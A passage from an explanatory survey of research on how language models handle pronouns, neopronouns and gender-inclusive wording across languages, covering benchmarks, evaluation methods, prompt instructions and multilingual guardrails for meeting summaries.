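| Qwen-Turbo | 88.8 / 76.3 | 64.4 / 79.4 | 49.1 / 48.2 | 73.5 / 88.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.3 / 80.3 | 94.2 / 98.4 | 64.9 / 89.2 | 85.4 / 97.9 |

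In the original 2023 version of the test, models averaged 7.6% on neopronouns without examples, so the best models improved greatly in two years. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy on "he" jumped from 21% to 77.9% after a few examples, which suggests that it mainly had trouble with the format of the task rather than with the word itself. Tang and colleagues suggest instead that the model had seen too little English. With examples, accuracy on "he" fell in the other four models.

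Because the prompt lists every form, the model only has to pick the right one. Qwen-Turbo still got only 34.2% of independent possessives like "xyrs" right, compared with 91.2% of subject forms like "xe". The GIFI benchmark also covered models up to the GPT-4o generation, but its neopronoun scores were much lower, which shows that the result depends strongly on the task.

In a second task, models saw a name and a pronoun in a sentence and chose whether the person was most likely male, female or non-binary. The 19,800 sentences included many unusual combinations, such as a woman's name with "he". GPT-4o answered 99.2% correctly on average. Tang and colleagues also describe Claude 4 Sonnet as near-perfect, but in their table it scored only 41.7% on women's names with "he". Qwen2.5-72B scored 52.8% on the same combination. These models may have given more weight to the name than to the pronoun,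 but the published accuracy figures don't show whether their wrong answers were "female" or "non-binary". The scoring also counts only "male" as correct for "he", although some non-binary people use "he".

### How tokenizers split neopronouns

An earlier explanation for poor results on neopronouns was that the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens before the model processes it, splits them into pieces. Many tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts from small pieces and repeatedly merges the pairs that occur together most often. "Her" is common enough to become a single token, but the rarer "xem" stays in two pieces, "x" and "em", which also appear in many unrelated words.

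*Tokenization Matters* (Ovalle, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2023) measured this splitting. The ten forms of "he" and "she" took 12 tokens, or 1.20 per form, because only "himself" and "herself" needed two. The neopronouns averaged 1.87 tokens per form. The researchers then tested Pythia, a family of small open models. Depending on their size, these models chose "he" correctly in 73% to 97% of cases and "xe" in fewer than 1%. They also tended to choose ungrammatical phrases in which a word such as "the" or "these" preceded "xe", which suggests that they did not treat it as a pronoun.

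To avoid splitting the neopronoun, Ovalle and colleagues gave each of its forms its own token and fine-tuned the models on text that contained them. Accuracy reached 58.4% at best, compared with 14.1% after fine-tuning with the ordinary tokenizer. Splitting therefore hindered these small models, but it can be overcome, since GPT-4o, which also uses byte-pair encoding, scored 96.1% on "xe" in the 2025 evaluation without special tokens.

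### GRUFF, a German benchmark from 2026

In German, the noun often determines the pronoun. "The vet" in English doesn't specify gender, so "he" would be an assumption. "Die Tierärztin" means a female vet, so "er" (he) would be a mistake. After the masculine "der Tierarzt", ordinary grammar calls for "er" even if the writer means a vet of any gender, so any assumption about gender comes from the noun rather than the pronoun.

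Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam (2026), in *GRUFF*, tested whether models use this information. Their sentences cover 60 occupations and combine masculine, feminine and two kinds of gender-inclusive nouns with "er", "sie" (she) and the neopronouns "xier" and "en". A typical item introduces a vet with a pronoun and leaves a gap for the same pronoun in a later sentence. Up to five sentences about another person with a different pronoun come in between. From more than seven million possible items, the researchers drew three samples of 2,880 for each number of intervening sentences. Human annotators filled the gap correctly in all 600 items they checked.

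The seven models were all released by the end of 2024. Four were older models that fill gaps using the text on both sides, and three, including Llama 3.3 70B, generate text from left to right. Without an introductory sentence, they matched "er" and "sie" to the noun almost perfectly but almost never chose a neopronoun after an inclusive noun. They could reuse neopronouns when the introductory sentence contained them.

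Sentences about another person caused many errors, even though the noun still showed the right gender. In most of these errors, the model repeated that other person's pronoun. With an introduction and zero to five intervening sentences, average accuracy was 66.5% for "er", 63.2% for "sie", 66.7% for "xier" and 23.5% for "en". The first three did not differ statistically significantly. The score for "en" stayed low when the researchers swapped the inclusive nouns that went with the two neopronouns.

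Mewes and colleagues found only weak occupational stereotyping. Some of the strongest tendencies ran against common stereotypes, with masculine pronouns for hairdressers and feminine ones for stockbrokers. These tendencies also varied between grammatical cases and between models. The researchers attribute the weak stereotyping to German grammar, which repeats the person's gender on the article and the noun. An earlier English test with the same design, RUFF (2024), found lower accuracy for "she" than for "he".

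GRUFF included no reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Mewes and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Vagrant Gautam in which such models barely beat chance on the English task with a second person, a task on which humans make virtually no errors.

### Five ways of counting

The tests above count errors in different ways. GRUFF uses templates, which are prepared sentences with a gap for a pronoun. A program fills the gap with each pronoun in turn, and the version to which the model assigns the highest probability counts as its answer. This method needs little compute and is easy to repeat, but it puts a neopronoun that is split into two tokens at a disadvantage, because its probability is the product of two numbers below 1. Researchers reduce this penalty by averaging over the tokens.

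Another approach is to let the model write freely and then look for errors in its text. The simplest program checks only the first pronoun. Others use word lists to check for words such as "man" and "girl" as well. Doyen and Todirascu used a large list of this kind for their French counts, but a list alone doesn't show whom a word refers to. For rewritten texts, researchers can also compare the model's edits with an editor's and calculate precision and recall, as in the Polish experiments discussed later.

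Human raters can keep track of which person is which throughout a text, but they are slow and expensive. LLM judges imitate human ratings at a much lower cost.

### How often the methods conflict

Subramonian and colleagues tested whether template scores and free text give the same results. They took three English datasets, MISGENDERED, TANGO and RUFF, and adapted each to both methods. They cut off the MISGENDERED and RUFF templates before the gap and let the model continue. In a second version, they filled the gap with the correct pronoun before the model continued. TANGO already consisted of openings for free text, so they turned the models' continuations into templates. For example, one opening refers to Jaime, an actor, as "they", and a small Llama model continued with "she". The matching template replaces that "she" with a gap, where the program compares "he", "she", "they" and "xe".

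The researchers tested six open models from the Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Mixtral families. The two methods gave conflicting results on 20.2% of all items and on 24.2% of the items with "xe".

Even when two methods agree on four items out of five, much of that agreement could be chance. If a model is right 90% of the time under both methods and its errors fall on unrelated items, the methods will still agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of items. Subramonian and colleagues therefore also calculated a correlation, in which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. For MISGENDERED, it was close to 0 for nearly every model and pronoun, so a wrong answer in the template was almost no help in predicting whether the model would misgender the same person in free text. For TANGO, the correlation ranged from about 0.40 to 0.76.

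TANGO probably did better because its templates came from sentences the models had written. The other templates force a choice inside a sentence that the model might never produce, and the words after the gap also affect the score. In free text, the model chooses each word based only on the preceding words, and it sometimes picks a less probable word. Template scores are still useful for studying what a model has learned about grammar, which is how Mewes and colleagues use them, but they are poor predictors of how many errors a meeting summary will contain.

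### What human raters found

Free text can also be scored inaccurately. Two of the researchers read 2,400 continuations and marked whether each used the correct pronoun throughout, misgendered the person anywhere, or used no pronoun for them. They agreed on 96% of the 200 texts that both had read. The automatic method, which looked only at the first pronoun, agreed with them less often for many of the models.

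The method missed errors that came after the first pronoun. In one of the researchers' examples, the continuation correctly uses "xe" for Dennis in the first sentence but "he" in the second. The method also reported errors where there were none, because the first pronoun referred to someone else or "them" referred to things.

Models also often avoided pronouns by repeating the name or occupation. The automatic method counts this as correct because it finds no wrong pronoun. But Llama 3.1 70B avoided pronouns particularly often for people who use "xe", while producing the other pronouns correctly. Such a model may have a low error rate and still treat these people differently, as a model that over-neutralises does.

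Models also used unnecessary gendered words other than pronouns. For example, after a statement that Elizabeth's pronouns were "he/him/his", one model wrote that Elizabeth was a girl. Such words were much more common in MISGENDERED, which uses personal names, than in RUFF, which uses occupations. Subramonian and colleagues counted them separately because whether such a word misgenders a real person depends on that person and the context.

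They did not test LLM judges, which have problems of their own. Sitaram and colleagues had to repeat in their instructions to GPT-4o that an assumption is not a mistake, because earlier versions of the judge had confused the two. Even then, its agreement with human raters was moderate for assumptions (a kappa of 0.42) and poor for mistakes (0.14). The instructions also define a mistake as a reference to "a different gender", so a judge could easily fail to count "they" for Anna as a mistake.

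Kotek and colleagues gave their judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the narrower task of identifying the pronouns that the rewritten text used for the main person, and they checked its answers by hand. The same approach could work for meetings if a judge listed each participant's pronouns in the transcript and in the summary. A program could then compare the two lists and flag Anna's change from "she" to "they" as a mismatch.

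## What an instruction in the prompt can do, and how grammar limits it

The instruction "Use gender-inclusive language" does not specify which wording counts as inclusive, as the Real Academia Española's two definitions show. It also does not specify which forms the writer prefers or how to write about people whose gender is known. Longer instructions settle these points in separate parts.

### The parts of an instruction

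The table takes apart an invented instruction for a company that writes to schools in German.

| Part | Example | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Bare request | "Use gender-inclusive language." | The masculine generic is unwanted |
| Permitted forms | "Use neutral nouns such as 'Lehrkraft' and pairs such as 'Lehrerinnen und Lehrer'. Do not use the gender star." | Which wording counts as inclusive |
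| Order of preference | "Use a neutral noun if there is a common one, and a pair otherwise." | Which form to choose, and what to do when the first choice is missing |
| Exceptions | "Keep 'she' or 'he' for people whose pronouns the text states. Do not change quotations." | Where the rule stops |
| Worked examples | "Jeder Lehrer braucht einen Schlüssel" becomes "Alle Lehrkräfte brauchen einen Schlüssel" (every teacher needs a key) | How the rest of the sentence changes |

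If the instruction doesn't list the permitted forms, a model could write pairs in one paragraph and gender stars in the next. Both would satisfy the request, but some employers would not accept both. According to Pomerenke, in 2021 one German federal research institute recommended the gender star, while the family ministry advised against all special characters.

Ranking the gender-inclusive forms in the prompt matters because no single form works in every sentence. German has a common neutral noun for a teacher, "Lehrkraft", but no equally common one for a single doctor. If the prompt gives no second choice, the model may fall back on the masculine "Arzt" (doctor).

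An instruction without exceptions would make the model use gender-neutral wording where it shouldn't, such as for Anna in the hospital meeting. Exceptions can also preserve official names and gendered terms for all-male groups.

In the worked example above, the noun becomes plural, and the word for "every" and the verb change to match. But examples cover only some cases, and a model can make mistakes on the others.

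In 2022, Pomerenke gave GPT-3 (175 billion weights) a one-line request to replace masculine forms, along with one worked example, the plural "Studenten" (students) rewritten in four styles. The model then had to rewrite "Die Bürger wählen einen neuen Präsidenten" (the citizens elect a new president). It handled the plural well, producing "Die Bürgerinnen und Bürger" and the participle "Die Wählenden" (those voting). But in all four styles it made the president a woman, "eine neue Präsidentin". The prompt didn't show how to rewrite a singular noun with an article and an adjective.

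On Pomerenke's benchmark, GPT-3 found 76% of the words it should have flagged, and half of its flags were correct. In 25% of cases, one of its top five suggestions matched the wording in real texts. His rule-based program did better on all three measures (89%, 82% and 44%), but it took more than 1,200 lines of code, while GPT-3 needed a six-line prompt. He described GPT-3's results as "sometimes perfect and sometimes stupid". Its other typical mistakes were to use only the feminine form and to add so many gender signs that the text became hard to read.

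### One instruction in five languages

Suppose a company with offices in five countries gives a model one instruction, "Avoid gendered terms for people", and the model has to apply it to the sentence "A new teacher has arrived". The neutral versions below are examples, and other wordings are possible.

| Language | Usual sentence | Neutral version | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | A new teacher has arrived. | The same | Nothing |
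| German | Ein neuer Lehrer ist angekommen. | Eine neue Lehrkraft ist angekommen. | Article, adjective, noun |
| French | Un nouveau professeur est arrivé. | Une nouvelle personne enseignante est arrivée. | Article, adjective, noun, participle |
| Polish | Przyszedł nowy nauczyciel. | Przyszła nowa osoba ucząca. | Verb, adjective, noun |
| Turkish | Yeni bir öğretmen geldi. | The same | Nothing |

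In English, only the nouns and pronouns that refer back to a person need attention, and models sometimes choose neutral ones without being asked. In the rewriting test by Kotek and colleagues, one message mentioned a gift for "my husband". Gemini 2.0 Flash called the message's writer "the customer" and wrote "their husband".

German needs three changes, but the result is ordinary German because "Lehrkraft" is an established word. It is grammatically feminine, so the article and adjective take feminine endings and a later pronoun would be "sie", which also means "she". A program that searched for feminine words would wrongly report that the model had made the teacher a woman. For nouns without a neutral counterpart, people have proposed new neutral endings and articles. Mewes and colleagues included two such systems in GRUFF, but neither is part of standard German.

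In French, the participle "arrivé" has to agree as well. A noun with one form for everyone, such as "spécialiste" (specialist), doesn't solve the problem in the singular, because the writer still has to choose between "un" and "une". "Personne enseignante" (teaching person) avoids the choice, but it sounds stiff for a colleague who has just walked in.

Polish has no articles, but its past-tense verbs show gender, so every word of the sentence changes. The noun is the main difficulty, because Polish has no generally accepted neutral title for one teacher. "Osoba ucząca" means "a person who teaches", which could also describe a parent or a private tutor. Naming both, "nauczyciel lub nauczycielka", is more natural, but the instruction forbids it because both nouns are gendered. A model will therefore often be unable to follow the instruction and write natural Polish at the same time. To follow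 the instruction, it would also have to remove "nauczycielka" from a sentence about a woman who uses that title. Because of such difficulties, Wróblewska and Żuk based their Polish system prompt on forms that mark gender.

The Turkish sentence needs no change. The instruction would affect only a few words, such as "iş adamı" (businessman), which has the neutral alternative "iş insanı" (businessperson). Gender becomes a problem again in translation. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026) covers translation from Basque, which hardly marks gender, into Spanish and French. All the tested systems, including GPT 5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, used masculine job titles too often. An instruction for Turkish users who translate their texts therefore has to account for the target language's grammar.

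The same five words have no effect on two of the sentences, work well in one, and produce stiff or unnatural wording in the other two. Sitaram and colleagues instead wrote guardrails with native speakers of 42 languages and dialects.

### When the neutral word means something else

Another way to avoid a masculine plural in French is to name the group instead of its members. "Les lecteurs assidus financent le journal" (avid readers fund the newspaper) can become "Le lectorat assidu finance le journal" (the avid readership funds the newspaper). The grammatical gender of a collective noun like "lectorat" does not depend on who is in the group. Because the new noun is singular, the article, adjective and verb change too.

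For *GeNRe*, Doyen and Todirascu (2025) compiled a dictionary of 315 such nouns and wrote a program that makes the replacements. A grammatically correct replacement can still change a sentence's meaning. In one of their examples, Niger's army regrets the loss of an armoured vehicle "détruit par les soldats nigériens" (destroyed by Nigerien soldiers). After the replacement, the vehicle has been destroyed by the army as an institution rather than by some soldiers. The dictionary offers other substitutes for "soldats", including the words for battalion, infantry and regiment, but each describes a particular kind of unit. Doyen and Todirascu left out "duo" and "trio" because these nouns fix the size of the group.

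They also tested how much instruction a model needs. They gave the February 2024 version of Claude 3 Opus 500 sentences from Wikipedia and the European Parliament that they had already rewritten by hand. They compared the results using the word error rate, which counts the words someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the model's version into theirs.

| Version | Word error rate |
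|---|---|
| Original sentences, unchanged | 12.5% |
| Claude, asked to use collective nouns | 12.3% |
| Claude, told which collective noun to use | 4.5% |
| Claude, asked to correct the program's output | 10.1% |
| The program alone | 3.8% |

By this measure, the bare request was hardly better than doing nothing. The measure somewhat overstates the request's errors, because it also counts a good collective noun as an error if it differs from the one in the reference. But many of the errors were real. GPT-4o mini, as a judge, attributed 238 errors of meaning to the bare request. In one sentence, a Swedish king's debt "aux marchands de Lübeck" (to the merchants of Lübeck) became a debt "au négoce" (to the trade). Supplying the noun removed most of the difference from the reference, which is good evidence for listing the permitted forms.

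When asked to correct the program's output, Claude unexpectedly made it worse, even though the output was close to the reference. In one case, it changed "la rébellion cachée" (the hidden rebellion) back to the masculine "les rebelles cachés" (the hidden rebels). A company that uses one prompt for inclusive wording and another for proofreading could have the same problem.

Professional translators can also change the meaning when they have to stay neutral. For *Mind the Inclusivity Gap*, Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2025) commissioned neutral translations of sentences such as "Pensioners are in favour of strengthening criminal law". In Spanish, "pensionistas" is the same for women and men, but the usual article "los" is masculine. One translator avoided the article by writing "Hay pensionistas que están a favor" (there are pensioners who are in favour), which changed a statement about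 pensioners in general into one about some of them.

Neutral wording may also do less to make women visible. Doyen and Todirascu cite two 2023 studies, by Spinelli and colleagues and by Tibblin and colleagues, which suggest that it counters male bias less effectively than other inclusive forms. Doyen and Todirascu chose it partly because French speakers object to it less than to forms with added signs. Anyone listing permitted forms therefore has to decide whether acceptance or the effect on readers matters more.

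### What a German system prompt changed

*Tackling the Generic Masculine* (Schmidt and Hess, April 2026) measured the effect of a complete system prompt on German answers written by mistral:7b, a small open model. The prompt prohibited the masculine generic and recommended neutral constructions, especially participles used as nouns, such as "Mitarbeitende" (employees) and "Studierende" (students). If an answer needed first names, it had to contain as many women's names as men's.

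The researchers wrote 50 situations, ten in each of five categories: work, professional roles, personal characteristics, everyday life, and requests that assign the model a role ("As a teacher ..."). Each situation had a masculine, a feminine and a neutral version, for a total of 150 prompts. An English equivalent would be three requests for the daily tasks of an actor, an actress and a performer.

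A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, classified each answer into one of four categories. "Masculine" and "feminine" were for gendered forms, "neutral" was for words like "Lehrkraft", and "mixed" was for pairs and typographic forms. Schmidt and Hess then calculated a neutrality score, which is the share of answers that were neutral or mixed, and a match score, which is the share of answers whose category matched the gender of the prompt.

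The first two rows of the table below show their results, and the other two show what two imaginary models would score on the same 150 prompts.

| Model and behaviour | Neutrality score | Match score |
|---|---|---|
| mistral:7b without a system prompt | 12% | 47% |
| mistral:7b with the system prompt | 42% | 24% |
| Imaginary: always neutral | 100% | 33% |
| Imaginary: feminine after feminine prompts, otherwise neutral | 67% | 67% |

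The system prompt more than tripled the neutrality score, but 58% of the answers were still masculine or feminine. Neutral and mixed answers became more common, and masculine generics became rarer. The published scores combine neutral and mixed answers, so they don't show whether the model mainly followed the advice to use participles.

Schmidt and Hess expected the match score to fall, since a neutral answer to a masculine prompt no longer matches it. Such an answer is often an improvement, because the user may have written a masculine generic. Neutral answers to feminine prompts are harder to defend. If a user asks about an actress and the answer refers to "people who act", it drops her gender but still counts as a success under the neutrality score. The last row of the table suggests a better target, which an instruction could express as an exception for people whose gender the user has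 specified.

The match score of 24% is also lower than the 33% that a model would get by always writing neutrally. One likely reason is that mixed answers never match any prompt, even a neutral one. Answering a neutral question about teaching staff with "Lehrer\*innen" lowers the match score, although few users would call it a mistake.

The judge's reliability is uncertain. When it classified the answers a second time, 99% of the classifications were the same, but it could have made the same mistakes both times. The researchers checked the results by hand for plausibility but did not report how often human raters agreed with the judge.

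Grammar also limits the recommended participles. The plural "die Mitarbeitenden" is neutral, but in the singular the article shows gender, as in "der Mitarbeitende" and "die Mitarbeitende". The system prompt would need to recommend a different form for the singular.

### From no instruction to worked examples in Italian

The English phrase "the citizens" shows no gender, but Italian and Spanish grammar requires a translator to choose a masculine form, a feminine form or a different phrase. The GeNTE dataset, first published in 2023, contains 1,500 English sentences from the European Parliament with Italian translations. Half of the sentences give no information about gender and should be translated neutrally. The other half contain a cue such as "he" or "Mrs", and their translations should keep the gender.

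*Towards Gender-Inclusive Machine Translation* (Piergentili, 2026) reports that when nobody asked for neutral wording, Amazon Translate, DeepL and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 produced fully or partly neutral Italian for only about 3% of sentences without a gender cue. Most of these neutral translations were accidental, for example because a model chose a verb whose participle doesn't have to agree with the speaker.

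With three worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 translated 65% to 70% of the sentences completely neutrally and about another 15% partly. One prompt contained little more than English sentences with a gendered and a neutral translation of each. It did as well as a prompt more than twice as long that went through the rewriting step by step. Results were also similar whether the examples contained nouns that were common in the test, such as "fishermen", or nouns that never appeared in it, such as "musicians", so GPT-4 was not just copying replacements from the prompt. Every prompt that aimed at neutrality contained examples, so the experiment does not show how well GPT-4 would have done with only a request.

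Three Italian speakers also rated whether the neutral wording was acceptable. With the best prompts, they found more than 60% of it acceptable and roughly 20% to 30% borderline. GPT-4 translated "rapporteur" as "chi ha redatto la relazione" (the person who wrote the report), but a rapporteur presents a report and may not have written it. It translated "journalists" as "persone che lavorano nel giornalismo" (people who work in journalism), which would include a newspaper's accountant. The raters almost always agreed on whether a sentence was neutral, but only moderately on whether it was acceptable. For the sentence about journalists, two mainly disliked the repetition of "persone", while the third objected to the change in meaning.

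### Recognising when to be neutral and producing neutral text

Savoldi and colleagues extended GeNTE to Spanish, German and Greek under the name mGeNTE, with 1,500 sentences for each language. They tested five open models released in 2024: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B, Gemma 2 9B and Phi 4 14B. They had started with ten and dropped those that translated badly or ignored the required format.

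Their full prompt had four components:

- a role, that of a translator who specialises in gender-neutral language
- a rule to keep gender where the English sentence clearly indicates it and to write neutrally elsewhere
- guidelines that recommended neutral synonyms, collective nouns and rephrasing, and prohibited masculine generics, pairs and newly invented endings
- four worked examples, two gendered and two neutral

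The researchers tested four versions of the prompt: the full prompt, one without the role, one without the guidelines, and one without either. All four included the rule and the examples. With five models and four languages, this makes 80 combinations.

Before each translation, the model had to label the English sentence "gendered" or "neutral". This let the researchers distinguish whether a model failed to identify a sentence that called for neutral wording, or identified it but couldn't produce that wording.

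Most combinations of model and language exceeded 85% accuracy on the first task, and even the smallest models did well. The models also correctly translated nearly all sentences with a gender cue. They were much less reliable at writing neutral translations. After labelling a sentence "neutral", many combinations translated it neutrally less than half the time. Only Qwen in Spanish and German, and Phi in German, followed their own labels more consistently.

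Spanish and German had the highest rates of neutral translation, and Italian and Greek the lowest. The low Greek rate is unsurprising because the models were generally worse at translating into Greek. Their Italian was otherwise good, so translation quality doesn't explain the low Italian rate. Italian and Greek mark gender on some verb forms as well as on nouns and adjectives, which gives a model more words to make neutral. Savoldi and colleagues also suggest that German texts may contain more inclusive language for models to learn from.

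Neutral translations were most frequent when the prompt included both the role and the guidelines, and least frequent when it included neither. Large models gained more from these additions than small ones, and without them Llama 3.3 70B did no better than the small models. Qwen performed best overall.

The gap between labelling and translating makes sense, because a model can choose a label just by checking for words like "he" or "Mrs". To translate "pensioners" neutrally into German, it has to find a phrase such as "die Menschen in Rente" (people in retirement) and fit the rest of the sentence around it, even though "die Rentner" is the more common continuation.

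The researchers looked for signs of this difference inside Qwen by estimating how much each word in the prompt contributed to each part of the output. The label depended mostly on the rule, while the neutral translations depended more on the guidelines and on the neutral sentences in the worked examples. The label contributed about equally to neutral and non-neutral translations, so writing "neutral" first did little to steer the translation. This analysis covers one model, and contribution scores only estimate causes, but it suggests that adding examples in the target language is a better first step for improving such a prompt than explaining the rule at greater length.

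### How the automatic evaluation works

The researchers used GPT-4o to judge these translations because a program cannot score them by comparing them with one correct answer. Three professionals who neutralised the same 200 sentences chose identical wording in only 9% to 15% of cases, depending on the language.

The judge first lists every phrase in the translation that refers to people. It then classifies each phrase as masculine, feminine or neutral based on the people it describes, regardless of grammatical gender. A Greek or German phrase with a feminine or neuter noun for "person" therefore counts as neutral. Next, it checks whether the English sentence justifies each gendered phrase. Names are not evidence of gender, so "he" for Michael counts as an error. Finally, it labels the whole translation as neutral, correctly gendered or wrongly gendered.

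A translation counts as neutral only if every phrase about people is neutral. A single masculine participle makes it fail, so the standard is strict for long sentences.

Native speakers checked the method on 1,000 translations. GPT-4o's labels of neutral or gendered matched theirs in 92% of cases, ranging from 89% in German and Greek to 96% in Spanish. Qwen 2.5 72B, an open alternative, reached 85%. These figures are much better than those for the judge of meeting summaries in the previous section, probably because this judge is given one sentence at a time and an explicit list of steps. It does not assess whether the neutral wording is natural or keeps the meaning, so "people who work in journalism" would count as neutral.

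### Results with newer models

GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, did considerably better on a related task. Piergentili gave it 750 Italian sentences with gendered wording, mostly masculine generics, and asked for neutral versions, with eight worked examples in the prompt. According to the GPT-4o judge, 89% of the results were neutral. On a separate measure of similarity in meaning, they averaged 0.931, almost the same as the 0.933 for rewrites by professionals.

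The open models in the same test, including Llama 3.3 70B and the Qwen3 family, were far behind. They seldom invented content, but they often left masculine words unchanged. Lengthening the prompt with guidelines or translating the instructions into Italian made no consistent difference. Guidelines did help in mGeNTE, but its prompts contained only two neutral examples. The prompts in this test contained eight, so the guidelines may have had little to add.

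Rewriting is also easier than translation in one respect, because all 750 sentences needed neutral wording and GPT-4.1 never had to decide whether to keep someone's gender. The result therefore does not show how often it would remove gender that should be kept.

Papers from 2026 on such instructions still mostly cover models from 2023 to 2025, and current models may well make fewer mistakes. The best of these results so far is 89%, which means that about one sentence in nine still contained gendered wording. If the errors were independent, a letter with ten such sentences would be entirely neutral about 31% of the time (0.89^10).

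## Guardrails written with native speakers of 42 languages and dialects

Researchers wrote the instructions in the previous section themselves, and most covered only one language. Sitaram and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft, worked with native speakers to develop a separate guardrail for each of 42 languages and dialects. They measured whether the guardrails reduced gender assumptions and gender mistakes in meeting summaries. The list includes national varieties, such as German in Germany and in Switzerland, because speakers in different countries can disagree about the same form.

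### From a style guide to a guardrail

The team started from a style guide with advice on inclusive writing for each language. The makers of the application under test already used this guide to adapt their product for other countries. An outside agency then recruited ten native speakers of each language, who rated their agreement with the guide from 1 (lowest) to 5 (highest) and could comment on how their language handles gender neutrality. The researchers asked them to consider everyone who might use the application.

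Agreement averaged 4.2, compared with 4.7 for English. Speakers of most languages wanted only small corrections. Korean speakers noted that people rarely use the pronouns for "he" and "she" in everyday speech, and Japanese speakers noted that nouns are more common than pronouns. Speakers of Estonian, Finnish, Hungarian, Indonesian and Turkish commented on whether rules about pronouns were needed at all.

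| Language | Agreement | Comments from speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Welsh | 4.8 | Neutral wording is simple |
| Spanish | 4.7 | Some neutral wording produces malformed sentences |
| Norwegian | 4.6 | Neutral wording is simple |
| Russian | 4.5 | A plural pronoun for one person is very unnatural |
| Ukrainian | 4.5 | Generic terms and the passive are gaining ground |
| Greek | 4.2 | Generic terms and the passive are gaining ground |
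| Arabic | 4.2 | Politically correct wording can be ungrammatical |
| Croatian | 3.9 | The changes don't fit the language, and someone will always object |
| German (Switzerland) | 3.8 | Speakers disagree about the gender star |
| German (Germany) | 3.7 | Speakers disagree about the gender star |
| Hebrew | 3.4 | Dots and dashes inside words are unacceptable and disrupt reading |

Many comments were about politics as much as grammar. One Croatian speaker compared the task to "trying to install a jet engine onto a Harley-Davidson". An English speaker said it took about half of a book to get used to its singular "they", and expected some readers to reject such books. A Russian speaker warned that neutral wording might cause offence.

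Speakers of several gendered languages also said that people commonly use the masculine plural as a neutral form outside formal writing. That is a fair description of usage, but the French and German experiments on the masculine generic suggest that readers still think of men more readily. A survey like this can establish which wording speakers will accept, but not how that wording affects readers.

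The scores are also rough. With ten people per language, one person changing a rating from 5 to 1 lowers the average by 0.4, which is the whole difference between the overall average and Swiss German. Three quarters of the participants had training in linguistics, so they may have cared more about grammar than ordinary users do. Only 2% described themselves as non-binary, although non-binary people are among those a meeting summary is most likely to misgender. If that 2% share holds for all 420 people surveyed, about eight were non-binary, and at least 34 of the 42 groups had no non-binary member.

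The speakers rated the style guide before the team revised it, so the 4.2 rating applies to the initial version. They might have rated the final guardrails higher, particularly in languages where the revision addressed a specific complaint.

### The revised German rule

German speakers disagreed about the recommendation to write forms such as "Schüler\*innen" (pupils) with a gender star. Some favoured it, while others objected that the main regulatory body for German spelling had not accepted the star. The revised guardrail recommends using the star sparingly, and only when the user has already used it.

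If a user asks for a reply to an email that begins "Liebe Kolleg\*innen" (dear colleagues), the model may use the star in its answer. If the email begins "Liebe Kolleginnen und Kollegen", the model has to use other inclusive forms, such as pairs and neutral nouns. Neither user gets a spelling they avoid, which removes the most likely cause of irritation. This part of the rule should be fairly easy for a language model to follow, because it tends to continue in the style of its prompt.

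The rule is harder to apply to meetings, the setting in which the team tested it. German speakers pronounce the star as a short pause before "innen", so whether it appears in a transcript depends on the transcription software as well as the speakers. It is also unclear who counts as the user. One participant may say "Kolleg\*innen" and another "Kollegen", while the person who requests the summary may have said nothing. A company adopting the rule would have to decide whose usage to follow, for instance that of whoever requests the summary.

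### Twenty meetings in each language

To test the guardrails, Sitaram and colleagues needed transcripts in many languages, with every participant's gender known. They found no suitable collection, so they created one with GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in 2024.

They wrote 20 scenarios set in hospitals, schools and workplaces and among friends. In one, a man, a woman and a person whose gender cannot readily be identified discuss the launch of a new brand of soap. GPT-4o wrote a transcript of each meeting in each language. Given a second prompt, it then checked whether the transcript matched the scenario and, if not, tried again with the feedback. After three or four rounds, native speakers corrected the transcripts by hand, paying special attention to the participant whose gender was supposed to remain unknown.

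Keeping a participant's gender unknown is easy in English, because people in a meeting mostly call themselves "I" and each other "you". In Russian, "I prepared" is "ya podgotovila" if the speaker is a woman and "ya podgotovil" if he is a man, so an ordinary sentence in the past tense reveals the speaker's gender. The editors had to avoid such sentences, and the researchers accepted some loss of meaning. The participant of unknown gender may therefore talk oddly in some languages, which would make these transcripts a different and possibly harder test than real meetings.

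GPT-4o then summarised every transcript twice, once with an ordinary prompt and once with the guardrail for that language added. The team had the budget for human evaluation in 27 of the languages, which it chose with language families in mind. Three native speakers of each language marked whether each summary contained a gender assumption and whether it contained a gender mistake, and rated its quality 0, 1 or 2. The quality score covered completeness, grammar, fluency and whether the summary identified the participants, but not gender errors.

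### What the human raters found

| Measure | Without guardrail | With guardrail | Languages that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries with a gender assumption | 70% | 24% | 96% |
| Summaries with a gender mistake | 26% | 14% | 54% |
| Average quality, out of 2 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 65% |

The guardrails cut gender assumptions by about two thirds and gender mistakes by nearly half. These averages come from about 540 pairs of summaries, covering 20 meetings in each of 27 languages, so neither improvement is likely to be due to chance. However, the 20 scenarios were the same in every language, and other kinds of meetings might have given different rates.

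Quality did not fall on average, although critics of inclusive wording often expect it to make texts clumsy. The raters would have had to deduct marks for poor grammar or fluency. The gain of 0.1 is tiny, though, equivalent to one summary in ten moving up by one grade.

In their published abstract, Sitaram and colleagues describe the guardrails as "very effective in reducing misgendering rates across all languages". This is nearly true for assumptions but wrong for mistakes, where only 54% of the languages improved. The claim also goes beyond the human evidence. Native speakers did not rate summaries in the other 15 languages and dialects, so any claim about those has to rest on GPT-4o's judgement of its own summaries.

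The three percentages in the last column do not quite fit 27 languages. They fit 26, with 25, 14 and 17 languages improving, so one language may have been left out of the calculation. If so, only 14 of the 26 languages improved on mistakes, and those 14 must have improved by at least 22 points on average for the overall average to fall by 12. In the other 12 languages, the guardrails would have made no difference or increased mistakes.

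Results for a single language are much less certain than the averages. With 20 summaries per language, one summary changes the rate by five percentage points. If five of the 20 contain a mistake, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 9% to 49%. The table counts a fall from five faulty summaries to three as an improvement, but a change of that size in either direction could easily be due to chance.

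### Why mistakes rose in some languages

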